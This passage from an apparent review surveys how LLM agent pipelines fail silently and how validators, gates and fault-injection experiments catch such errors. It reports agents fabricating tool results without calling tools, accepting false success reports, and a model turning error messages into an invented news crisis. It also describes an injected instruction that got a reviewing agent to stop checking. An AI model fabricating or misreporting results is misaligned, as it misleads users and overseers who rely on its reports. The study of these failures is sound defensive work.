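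Four of the seven frameworks divide the work among several agents, and most of their confirmed failures had passed through a reviewing agent. One task required code that opens a file chosen by the user. The planning agent split the task into reading the file and formatting the response, but omitted the rule that users must not access files outside one folder. The coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewing agent confirmed that the code was functionally complete and approved it, much as step 4 in the revenue example confirmed the percentage.

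In the confirmed cases, reviewers rarely flagged the flaw. These cases can't show how often reviewers catch flaws overall, because the collection contains only code that was still insecure at the end. It excludes runs in which a reviewer caught the flaw and the coding agent fixed it.

Different frameworks also often failed in the same way on the same task. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced code with the same confirmed type of weakness, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. On four tasks, six of the seven frameworks did so. Running the same model in a different framework therefore gives little assurance that it will make different mistakes, although the frameworks also shared tasks and prompts, which may explain some of the overlap.

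The first author judged all the candidates, and a second author independently judged 35 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Of the 170 confirmed cases, 39 are partial, meaning the agent made a relevant but incomplete attempt at a defence.

### Why 75% and 17% do not conflict

The 170 confirmed failures are 16.5% of the 1,030 runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 75.17% from Ma and colleagues, because the security study divides by all valid runs, including successful ones, while Ma and colleagues divide only by failures.

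One of Ma and colleagues' systems, which answers questions from retrieved documents, was right 70.6% of the time on average. If three quarters of its failures were silent, about 22% of its runs ended in a silent error. The same assumption gives about 39% for a second system, which had 48.3% accuracy. These estimates are rough, and the true values may be quite different, because the published totals don't show how the silent share varies between systems.

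The numerators also differ. The security study counts only weaknesses that its scanner and risk score could pick up, so it would not count a program that was secure but did the wrong thing in a way the tests missed. The researchers also chose later tasks to find more examples of rare or unclear patterns. That is sensible for building a classification, but it makes 16.5% unsuitable as an estimate of how common the problem is. Neither study shows how often agents fail silently in ordinary use.

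### A crisis that never happened

Wu's personal assistant, a system in ordinary use, ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly digest of its owner's notes, and sent the results through messaging apps. Between April and June 2026, Wu wrote full reports on 22 incidents in which the system failed while every automatic indicator still looked healthy. He sorted them by how the error escaped notice.

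| Class | Incidents | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the platform | 1 | A monitoring script's alarm worked on the development machine but not under the older command shell of the Mac in use |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
| Error swallowed or diluted | 5 | A free quota ran out, but after three relays the alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
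| Error turned into content | 4 | A model announced a software release that had not happened |
| Skipped step, or a blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days while the diagnostic tools lacked permission to look |

The single incident in the first row is an undercount, since Wu also lists six smaller events of that kind inside other incidents.

The fourth class is the one that Wu considers specific to language models, and he calls such failures "fail-plausible". In the clearest example, a nightly job was supposed to find common themes in about 290 notes. It went wrong as follows:

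1. Text copied from a website contained a malformed character. The program crashed partway through writing a request to a model, so the request was incomplete.
2. The receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job's logging function wrote that message to the output channel from which the next step collected its data. The message was stored as if it were a finding from the notes.
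4. A second model received a collection of error messages with instructions to find connections between them. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", Hugging Face being a website where developers share AI models.
5. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

Up to step 3, this was an ordinary programming error that a person reading the stored data would have recognised at once. Step 4 hid the error, because the user saw only fluent text about an invented event. Checking the final text would have required knowing that there was no crisis. A much simpler check at the handoff between steps 3 and 4 could have required every finding to name its source note and used code to look for the finding in that note. Wu's main repair, a single redirection that sends diagnostic messages to a separate channel, was simpler still.

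This kind of failure can happen without a model. In another incident, the model call behind a weekly review failed, and a fallback program sent leftover headings as if they were the review. The program always wrote in the status file that a model had produced the text, so the file did not reveal the failure. The result was plausible enough that the user overlooked the problem for weeks.

A similar problem affected the diagnosis of the 60-day backup failure. The operating system denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned nothing, and the assistant recorded "normal/empty". Wu later added a separate value for "access denied", which serves the same purpose as letting a reviewer answer "unverified".

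### How people found the errors

Readers noticed about 70% of the silent failures, making remarks such as "this digest looks shallow". That figure is approximate, and Wu warns that it may reflect an unusually attentive owner. Wu made such reading a weekly half-hour session in which nobody may write code. Tests caught almost none of the failures in the collection, largely because an error that a test caught would not have stayed silent.

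Wu also had a model criticise the previous day's output every day. It found real problems, including an invented claim and two bugs in its own program. It also wrongly reported that a text was truncated, because it had seen only a sample. A reviewing model can also fail silently, and Wu argues that it needs the same testing as the other components.

The silent phases of the incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour incident, the agent saved notes in a file whose name triggered special behavior in the surrounding program. From then on, the program made the model answer every message with a code word meaning "nothing to report", and another component deleted that word before sending. The user received nothing, although each part worked as its programmer had intended. Wu found that faults within code tended to be short-lived, while the longest-lasting ones occurred between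 components, where no test ran.

### Breaking something to test the alarm

Wu requires a sabotage test for every new check. Someone deliberately causes the fault that the check should detect, confirms that the check reports it, and then undoes the damage.

During one of these tests, no alarm appeared. The program that ran the checks looked for each check's code under a certain field name, but 67 checks had their code under a different name. For months, the program had run an empty piece of code for each of them, met no error and recorded a pass. In a separate incident, the program that summarised the results counted only checks with the status "fail". Crashed checks had the status "error", so the summary reported that all the rules held.

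Both faults are easy to make and nearly impossible to see from the outside, because a check that never runs produces the same output as a check that finds nothing wrong. A sabotage test, in which someone deliberately breaks the system, can distinguish the two cases in a few minutes. It doesn't measure what share of errors the check catches, because the tester chooses a fault that the check was written for.

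Wu also examined whether the existing rule checks could have stopped the first 15 incidents. They would have prevented none and given a partial warning in two. Twelve of the 15 involved a kind of fault that no rule covered. After adding new rules, Wu judged that 13 of the 15 would be at least half blocked from happening again. He concludes that such checks prevent old errors from returning but don't predict new ones.

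The 15 silent incidents exclude any fault that the rule checks caught on the day it arose, so the zero is weaker evidence than it appears. The finding that 12 incidents fell outside every existing category is more informative because it explains why the checks missed them.

### A spreadsheet check with measured rates

Wu's incidents leave out the errors that nobody noticed, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them. Dastidar obtained one by running Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, on 400 spreadsheet problems with known answers from the public benchmark SpreadsheetBench Verified. Dastidar used the same configuration that serves Leni's customers, but not their data.

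Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 edits the spreadsheet using a tool that writes formulas without calculating them, so the model can't read their results. After Opus saves the file, the spreadsheet program LibreOffice calculates every formula, and separate code reads the values back. A small model trained for this purpose compares the values with the task and flags anything that looks wrong. Opus then attempts a repair, and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

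The check ran on 397 of the 400 tasks.

| | Spreadsheet right | Spreadsheet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passed it | 357 | 32 |
| Check flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired) |

The validation layer caught 8 of 40 errors (20%), and 6 of the 8 repairs worked (75%). It raised no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below about 1%. The catch and fix rates are much less certain because there were so few errors. The data fit a catch rate from about 10% to 35% and a fix rate from about 40% to 93%. Dastidar also reports that the agent changed its work and went through a second round on 26 tasks, which is hard to reconcile with only eight flags.

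One likely reason for the low catch rate is that LibreOffice shows what a formula evaluates to, but not whether it is the formula the task needed. The small model has to judge that, and it can misread the task just as Opus did. The six repaired spreadsheets mostly had faults that recalculation reveals, such as a formula that LibreOffice evaluates differently from what Opus expected. Dastidar thinks a stricter comparison by code would have caught many of the 32 missed errors, but he has not yet sorted them by cause.

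Those 32 spreadsheets, 8% of the total, contained silent errors that a validation layer missed. Dastidar could count them because the benchmark has an answer key. If they had been customers' spreadsheets, the company would have delivered them as finished work. Its log would have shown eight alarms, all correct, so a team judging the check by that log would have thought it was excellent.

### How much the check contributed

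Dastidar also separates the contribution of the check from that of everything around it.

| Configuration | Spreadsheet tasks right |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 80.25% |
| With Leni's instructions and surrounding program | 89.75% |
| With the recalculation check as well | 91.25% |

Of the 11 points gained, 9.5 came before the check was added. The check added the other 1.5, which correspond to the six repaired spreadsheets. However, the middle configuration already had the model validate its own work, so some of the 9.5 points may also be due to checking. Dastidar took the figure for Opus alone from the benchmark's public ranking, where the model had a three-line prompt, and did not rerun it under his own conditions.

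On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require long chains of tool use, the check seems to have added about one point. Most of the rise from about 60% to 75.2% came from a planning agent and from sending each step to a suitable model. Several of these figures are internal estimates, so a one-point difference could easily be noise.

The clearest gain from a check came on BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that contain an invented premise, such as a method that doesn't exist. Leni splits each question into claims and has a small model accept or reject each one before the system answers. With Opus 4.6 as the main model, this raised correct rejections from 87% to 97%. To look for false alarms, Dastidar gave the system 100 difficult but legitimate questions, and it rejected none. But those questions were not written to resemble the ones with invented premises, so the two sets may have been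 easy to tell apart.

In a further trial, Dastidar had Opus check its own work instead of using the small spreadsheet checker. Only two spreadsheets were repaired, instead of six. This was a single run. The small checker was both independent and specially trained, and Dastidar did not try a general model that had taken no part in the work, so the result can't show which quality mattered.

### Using detectors to repair the prompts

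Leni's check works on each task as it happens. In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues at IBM (2026) instead used their detectors on recorded runs to find out what to change in CUGA, IBM's own agent for business tasks, which consists of several specialised agents.

AgentFixer has fifteen detection tools. By their descriptions, four run as ordinary code and eleven ask a language model for a verdict.

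| What the tools examine | Number | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Input to a model | 3 | A field that the instructions require is missing |
| The instructions themselves | 4 | An example contradicts a rule |
| Output against the instructions | 3 | The answer has the wrong format |
| Odd text in the output | 2 | A character sequence repeats excessively |
| Python code | 1 | The code has a syntax error |
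| Consistency within a step | 2 | The stated reasoning and the action disagree |

Unlike the checks discussed so far, the four tools for instructions look for faults that exist before any run starts. Repairing one of these faults can prevent errors in every later run.

Mulian and colleagues applied the tools to 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps. CUGA solved 14 of them with GPT-4o, 10 with Mistral Medium and 8 with Llama 4. The tools raised issues very often, and Mulian and colleagues report detection rates of 64% to 88%. Many of these issues, particularly the minor ones, did no harm because the models could handle small deviations.

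That many alarms may be acceptable for engineers looking for patterns, but a gate that responded to all of them would be useless because it would stop most of the work. Mulian and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many of the alarms concerned real faults. They grade issues by severity, so a gate could respond only to the critical ones.

Other tools try to locate the cause of a failure. One examined only the failed run, and another compared it with a successful run of the same task by a different model. The researchers themselves judged the comparison's explanation better in 12 of 26 pairs and never worse. One task was to find how many days remained on a Spotify subscription. The first tool attributed the error to the agent that wrote the final answer, but the comparison traced it to an earlier agent that had rounded incorrectly. Because the comparison needs a run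 known to be correct, it suits debugging better than live use.

The engineers used the reports to rewrite CUGA's prompts, correcting examples that contradicted the rules and making variable names consistent. They then tested the new prompts on 204 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks. The table shows how many tasks succeeded at least once in three attempts, with the average success rate in brackets.

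| Model | Before | After all changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% (41%) | 52% (45%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% (32%) | 46% (35%) |
| Mistral Medium | 35% (30%) | 42% (34%) |

Judging by the counts, the improvement for GPT-4o is real. In a task-by-task comparison, 10 tasks went from failure to success and one went from success to failure. The corresponding counts were 12 and 4 for Llama, and 8 and 2 for Mistral. By a simple sign test, splits as uneven as Llama's and Mistral's would occur by chance about one time in ten. Mistral's counts also imply a gain of three points, whereas the table gives seven.

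These numbers measure the effect of better prompts. No second group of engineers rewrote the prompts without the detectors' reports, and experienced people reading the same failed runs might have found many of the same faults. Nobody measured whether the tools saved time, but they may have saved a lot, since one of the logs was 200 megabytes.

### When builders evaluate their own systems

Leni, CUGA and the personal assistant were all evaluated by people who had built them. Dastidar is Leni's chief executive. Wu classified his incidents with Claude, the AI model that had helped write the system, the incident reports and the paper. No outsider repeated the classification.

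This doesn't make the results false, and builders have access to details that others lack. Dastidar also re-examined a score of 77.6% on GAIA that his company had reported earlier. When he regraded all 803 stored runs with the official scoring program, he found that the figure combined single attempts on some questions with the best of three on others. The score for single attempts was 75.2%. He has published the run records, so others can repeat the grading, but the small checking models remain private.

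Comparison groups are harder to obtain in a system that people depend on. Wu reports that certain patterns of invented reasoning fell by 53% to 92% in one job after he added safeguards. He also reports that incidents became rarer after he began removing old mechanisms before adding new ones. He was changing many other things during the same weeks and did not run a second assistant without the changes.

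## Experiments that plant errors in a pipeline

Experimenters can use fault injection to count the silent errors missing from Wu's records and to make the comparison he lacked. They run a task once normally and once with a deliberate error, such as a changed figure in a message between two agents, then look for that error in everything that follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) justifies the method on the usual grounds that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

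A planted error can end in three ways: something in the pipeline flags it, it disappears because no later agent uses it, or it reaches the result silently, without being flagged. If an experimenter plants 100 errors, of which 30 are flagged and 20 disappear, the other 50 were silent. Counting these outcomes depends on good records, so the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) stores matching traces of the normal and the faulty run.

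### A false cost figure passes through four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, planted errors in a pipeline of four agents:

1. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings.
2. The Analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from the Researcher's text.
3. The Writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words.
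4. The Reviewer checks whether the report is consistent with itself, without access to the filings.

The questions came from FinanceBench, a collection of 150 questions about company filings with expert-written answers. Singh and Pawar left out ten that produced no figures to alter. For each of the other 140, a program changed two or three figures as soon as the Researcher had finished, for a total of 346 changes. It shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

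In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the Analyst receives $71.2 billion and computes a rise of 8.3%. The Writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains, and the Reviewer approves the reasoning. A rise of 8.3% implies a previous figure of about $65.7 billion, so the correct figure would have given a fall of about 4%.

The example doesn't quite fit the experiment, since the change is only 12.8%. It also doesn't quite support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that rewriting destroys the evidence needed to check a claim, because the Writer's sentence still contains the figure $71.2 billion, which anyone with the filing could look up.

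### What two detectors found

Singh and Pawar applied two detectors to each agent's text. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without any source. The other was a number matcher, ordinary code that compared figures with a reference. In this first experiment, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Text by | GPT-4o | Number matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
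| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection became harder, mostly when the Analyst turned raw figures into changes and ratios. The matcher still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so the evidence for those errors had survived. At least one detector found 244 of the 346 errors at every stage.

Some of the 82 errors that neither detector found at the end may no longer have been in the report. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any whose figure an agent had dropped. In a later experiment, only 60.7% of the altered figures reached the final report, even though nothing had checked them. A report that drops an altered figure can still be wrong, because it may include a growth rate computed from that figure. Because the later experiment used a different model, nobody can work out how many of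 the 82 errors were hidden in the report and how many had disappeared.

Singh and Pawar report no false-alarm rate for GPT-4o. A model told to look for suspicious claims may flag many correct figures too.

Four other models also received the Researcher's text. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All the models found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, because a shift of several points often looks absurd, while a cost that is 13% too high at a large company does not. Without a source, a model can only judge whether a figure is plausible, unless it remembers the filing. These filings are public, so memory may have helped here, but it would not help with a private company's accounts.

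### Why the end check could not win

In the main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the agent pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first had no checks, and the second had a number matcher after the Reviewer. The third had a number matcher at every handoff, and each matcher attached a correction for the next agent to use.

| | No check | End check | Gates at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
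| Altered figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates made a large difference. Of the errors that survived in only one version, 163 survived in the version without checks and 9 in the version with gates.

The end check ran after the last agent had finished, and it could record an error but not correct it or stop the report. Its findings couldn't change the text, so the 2.3-point difference between 60.7% and 58.4% can only be variation between runs. The version with gates differed from the version with the end check in timing, number of checks and ability to correct errors. The experiment can't separate the effects of these three differences, so the middle column doesn't prove Singh and Pawar's conclusion that timing matters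 more than method.

A fairer comparison would have used an end gate that holds back a faulty report or returns it with the correct figures. Based on the matcher's 67.1% in the first experiment, such a gate might have flagged about two thirds of the planted errors. Fixing them at that point would still have required three agents to redo their work.

The same caution applies to the quality scores. The version with the end check scored 0.28 points higher than the version without checks, although the check changed nothing. The 0.51-point difference between that version and the one with gates may therefore be partly noise. The scoring model also had no access to the true figures, so its scores could not reflect whether a report was right.

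### What each gate caught

Most of the 346 errors were no longer in the text when the last gate ran. Singh and Pawar count all of them when they report that 89.3% of errors escape this gate, and they conclude from that figure that it is hardly worth running. The final column below divides the number of errors each gate flagged by the number still present when it ran.

| Gate after | Errors still present | Errors flagged | Catch rate among those present |
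|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last gate caught roughly 43% of the errors that reached it, a much lower share than the gate after the Researcher caught. But a team might well keep it, because a check that runs in code takes little compute.

Singh and Pawar also model the pipeline as a Markov process, meaning that an error's chance of escaping depends only on the form it has at the moment: raw fact, derived figure, narrative or invisible. An error then survives with a probability equal to the product of its chances of escaping each gate:

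$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 10.6\%$$

The measured survival was 16.2%, and they attribute the gap to reformatted numbers. However, the formula requires each gate's chance of missing an error that the earlier gates also missed, and the three factors don't measure that. The gate after the Researcher missed about 85 errors. By the formula, the other two gates should have caught about 48 of these, but they caught about 5. Their other alarms were for errors that had already been flagged. All three gates matched numbers in the same way, so a format that caused one to miss an error probably caused the others to miss it too.

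The repeated warnings may still have been useful. The gate behind the Researcher flagged three quarters of the errors, but 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the Analyst's text. They became rare only in the Writer's text. No version of the pipeline had only the early gate, so the experiment can't show whether a single warning would have been enough.

The experiment's design favours early checks because every planted error entered at the beginning. It included no errors introduced later, such as a ratio that the Analyst miscalculates or a figure that the Writer misquotes, and an early gate can't catch those. The data do support the idea that a figure is easiest to check while it is still in the form the source gives. Formulas for spacing checks along a chain are based on a constant catch rate, so the decline from 78% to 43% is a reason to check somewhat earlier than the formulas indicate.

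### What the gates compared the figures with

In the first experiment, the matcher's reference had three parts: the FinanceBench answer, the passages that experts had chosen as evidence, and the Researcher's text from before the alteration. The unaltered text is in effect an answer key to the planted errors, and no working pipeline has one. For the gates, Singh and Pawar mention only reference values and a tolerance of 2%. If the gates used the same three parts, their catch rate would probably be lower in a real pipeline. A real pipeline would also have to find the right passage in a long filing, which the experts had already done in the experiment.

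The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.4%, or one mistaken intervention in 266. This is the share of alarms that were wrong. Readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct figures that were flagged, because the paper doesn't report how many correct figures the gates examined. Also, 266 is the number of planted errors that at least one gate flagged. If the count went by planted error, it would leave out unnecessary flags on unaltered figures.

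In 87 of the 266 catches (32.7%), the wrong figure disappeared from the report but the right one did not replace it. The gates relied on the next agent to follow a note. Singh and Pawar propose putting the correct value directly into the agent's context.

Both pipelines ran on small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models might flag an odd figure more often. All the errors were numbers, which code can compare exactly. Singh and Pawar expect the same decline in medical and legal work, but they didn't test either field or shifts below 5%.

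### One wrong argument in a tool call

Errors in an agent's actions need a wider check than a comparison of figures. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, built a validator for agents that use simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. It is ordinary code and examines four things:

- **Tools:** whether the agent called every tool that the request required.
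- **Parameters:** whether those calls, as executed, had the right city, date or patient.
- **State:** whether the agent made exactly the right changes to stored data, such as one booking at the requested time.
- **Answer:** whether the required values are in the answer and every value there has support in the correct tool results or the request.

A run is correct only if it passes on every point that applies. The code can check this because most of the simulated tools always return the same result for the same input, so Gurram could recompute what the agent should have seen. The benchmark's stored solutions contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks, so the validator derives its requirements from the request instead.

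Gurram planted errors by changing one argument of the agent's first tool call to another valid value. For example, changing London to Manchester made the tool return Manchester's weather in the normal format, with no error message. The experiment compared 1,085 pairs of runs. The two runs in each pair used the same model and task, but only one had the changed argument.

| | Wrong without the planted error | Wrong with it |
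|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| 376 pairs in which the tool calls ran without errors | 26.3% | 71.0% |

In the lower row, agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks with the planted error that they had solved without it. They rarely noticed that the result was for the wrong city. Across all pairs, 286 correct results became wrong, and only 39 of those runs ended in a refusal, which is a clean failure. In 157, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument.

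Gurram had three language models judge the same pairs against the benchmark's reference texts. The judges found an increase of only 2.5 points in wrong answers, which could be due to chance, whereas the validator found an increase of 22 points. The reference texts were descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai" and contained no weather data, so the judges could not recognise a false temperature. An experimenter who plants a known error must therefore also be able to recognise the wrong results it causes.

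A simple validation layer did no better. It withheld the answer after two tool errors, or when the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The rule about tool errors fired in 3.2% of 374 runs with a planted argument and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. The rule about numbers can't help much either, because a tool called with the wrong argument still returns a number, as it did with the temperature in Manchester. On GPT-4o-mini's ordinary tasks, the layer withheld 186 answers, and the agent without the layer had been wrong in 100 of those cases. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 130 errors. Gurram suggests comparing the executed arguments with the request, which addresses the fault directly.

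### Results from tools that never ran

Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly reacted to the planted errors because it executed no tool in 165 of the 175 runs meant to contain an error, which left no call to corrupt. It often invented the tool's result instead. Across 13 models, the share of runs with fabricated tool results ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These shares are minimums because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

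The program that ran the models caused much of the problem. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs. In 462 of these, the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the program gave priority to the answer and ended the run before making the call. Stopping the model as soon as it has written a call, or rejecting an answer that follows an unexecuted call, would prevent much of this. With a standard interface for tool calls, one of the models called tools in 93.5% of runs instead of 61%.

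Fabricated results also passed the usual scoring, which only required an answer to share some words with the reference text. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under that method and 5.6% under the validator on the same runs.

Human annotators also misjudged some of the runs with planted errors. Three annotators marked 100 of these runs as right or wrong and agreed closely with one another. The validator's verdict differed from their majority verdict on 18 of the 85 runs it could judge. An adjudicator compared these 18 runs with the correct tool results and found the validator right in 16, the annotators right in none, and two ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. In four, the agent had correctly refused a request, such as booking an occupied slot, and the annotators had marked the refusal as a mistake.

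The annotators had the same uninformative reference texts as the judge models, so the result shows what careful people miss without evidence, not that code generally judges better than people. Only one person adjudicated, using the same tool results as the validator, and Gurram had developed some of the validator's rules while looking at the data. Gurram has since withdrawn several claims from earlier versions of the paper, which relied on judge models.

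### An update that never happened

Newer models also accept false tool results. *SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) planted errors in 1,191 runs by five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents handled customer service for a simulated airline and shop, and each had first solved the same task without the error.

In one experiment, an airline's system reported a successful change to a reservation but changed nothing. The agent could detect this by rereading the reservation, but in 101 of 141 runs it relied on the false report. In 57 of these it never saw the unchanged reservation and in 27 it saw it too late, so most of the failures came from not checking in time. In the other 17, it saw the unchanged reservation in time and relied on the report anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek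 V4 Pro did so in none of its 30.

The agents' habit of rereading also depended on a cue in the interface. When He and colleagues removed the cue, the number of runs that relied on the false report rose from 76 of the 115 matched runs to all 115. A pipeline that needs this check should perform it in code.

In another experiment, the system gave a false date that put the return flight before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, yet the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. One line of code comparing the two dates would have rejected it.

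### Fifteen kinds of fault in three systems

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted a much wider range of faults. Their 15 types include lost information, impossible plans, invented facts, malformed tool calls, contradictory instructions and duplicated messages. They planted the faults by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs and redirecting messages, and used GPT-5-mini to write those that had to sound plausible.

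These experiments tested three systems. In MetaGPT, agents write software in a fixed sequence and share a common pool of messages. In Camel, which was tested in an online shop, one agent gives instructions and another carries them out. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judging agent returns faulty answers for correction. The table gives the share of previously solved tasks that each system still solved. Results with DeepSeek-V3 come before the slash and results with GPT-5 after it.

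| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Camel | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated or misdirected messages | over 93% | not tested | not tested |
| Plan that nobody can carry out | 44% / 56% | not tested | over 89% |
| Invented facts | 23% / 45% | 71% / 61% | not tested |
| Unclear roles | 24% / 32% | 70% / 61% | 91% / 79% |
| Contradictory instructions | 14% / 12% | 12% / 13% | 17% / 17% |
| Order to trust other agents, plus errors | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 6% |

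Duplicated messages did little harm in MetaGPT because ordinary code filtered them out, but invented facts did far more damage. Jia and colleagues report that the agents' reasoning responded to invented facts in 100% of cases, but this figure includes failed responses, such as fully accepting the false information. In MetaGPT, the agents' reasoning successfully handled the invented fact in 11% of cases with DeepSeek-V3 and 42% with GPT-5.

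The bottom row covers a test that tried to disable a reviewer through its instructions. Table-Critic's judging agent was told to trust the answers without checking them. GPT-5 mostly complied, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instruction and kept finding errors. Few designers would want to rely on a model ignoring its instructions, and a gate in code would have run whether or not the model complied.

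Contradictory instructions are a less convincing test. One planted contradiction asks for a 10% discount on orders over $100 and limits the discount to $5. Code that deducts $5 satisfies this request, but Jia and colleagues treat it as impossible to satisfy and show an agent writing such code as an example of failure. The agent could sensibly have asked the user to clarify, but nothing in the request is strictly wrong.

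Jia and colleagues attribute much of Table-Critic's resilience to loops of criticism and revision. They may be right, but each system worked on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Other experiments gave conflicting results about which arrangement is safest. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) planted mistakes in one agent's messages. The conference version reports that a hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, while two other structures lost 10.5% and 23.7%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 29,000 runs with faults in the messages between agents. Hierarchies and sequences kept a success rate of about 3%, while a flat network kept 53% because the information had another route. In those runs, 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal.

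### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

A randomly shifted figure rarely matches another figure in the source, so a matcher that accepts any figure found in its reference would catch nearly all random shifts. But it would miss a misreading like the 52.0 in the revenue example. A more realistic experiment would replace figures with neighbouring figures from the same table.

An error's chance of being corrected also depends on when it is planted. *MASIF* (2026) classified naturally occurring step errors in multi-agent systems. The agent that made the error corrected it in 20.3% of cases and worked around it in another 14.3%, while another agent repaired it in only 1.4%. Singh and Pawar altered the figures after the Researcher had finished, so the agent most likely to correct an error had no opportunity to do so.

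Some methods choose errors for the damage they do. *Aegis* (2025) prompts a model to write errors that make the task fail. By default, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* puts mistakes in a fifth of the lines of every message from the faulty agent. Such settings are reasonable for testing a worst case, but they exaggerate the harm from an ordinary mistake.

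Natural errors at handoffs are also often omissions. *AgentAsk* (2025) examined 824 execution logs and traced most errors to agents that went beyond their abilities or passed on incomplete or unclear information. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists *AgentAsk*'s four error types as data gaps, drifting references, corrupted signals and missing capabilities. An altered figure fits at most one of these types, corrupted signals, and a check that matches numbers has nothing to compare when a figure is missing. When Jia and colleagues planted omissions, MetaGPT still solved over 90% of its tasks because agents could recover the information from the shared pool. Camel, which has no shared pool, solved about 67%.

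The best way to test whether planted errors are realistic would be to run the same check on planted errors and on mistakes the same agents made on their own, with people determining the correct answers for both sets. None of these experiments does that, so their catch rates are more useful for comparing two checks on the same errors than for predicting how many errors either check would catch in daily use.

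## Experiments with checks against an objective reference

The gates in Singh and Pawar's report pipeline could detect a wrong figure because they compared it with a reference value. Other pipelines have other kinds of reference, and each kind can be used to check only some things.

| Reference | What code can decide with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Whether a command or program is well formed | Whether it does what the user wanted |
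| File content | Whether the passage an agent wants to change exists, and only once | Whether the change is right |
| Database state | Whether a booking exists and what it contains | Whether the customer meant this booking |
| Written policy, turned into rules | Whether a rule forbids an action | Cases the policy omits or words vaguely |
| Test | Whether a program gives the expected result on certain inputs | All other inputs |
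| Source document | Whether a figure matches a given table cell | Whether that cell answers the question |

### Shell commands

Althoubi built his checker of shell commands from three separate checks:

1. **Syntax.** The shell's own parser reads the command without running it.
2. **Program.** A look-up confirms that the named program is installed.
3. **Options.** The checker compares each option, such as `--color`, with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual. If it can't extract a list, it lets the command through.

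The test used 1,986 valid commands from a public collection of examples. Commands were then altered to produce equal numbers of four kinds of error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an unknown long option and an unknown short option.

| Checks used | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
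| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Every false alarm occurred because the option check used an extracted list that lacked an option the program accepts. For example, the search program `grep` accepts both `--color` and `--colour`, so a checker whose list contains only `--color` would reject a valid command that uses `--colour`.

The catch rates depend heavily on how Althoubi made the errors. The first two checks catch exactly half of the errors because two of the four equally large groups contain the kinds they test for. They can't miss any of these, since Althoubi used the same parser and look-up to confirm that the altered commands were invalid. In the last row, abstaining on options with one dash and several letters caused no misses because no planted error had that form.

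Althoubi also tested the checks on 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so this test couldn't measure how often the checks catch an agent's own mistakes. Independently of the catch rates, he suggests that the syntax and program checks should block a command, while the option check should only warn the agent. A typical check takes under three milliseconds.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

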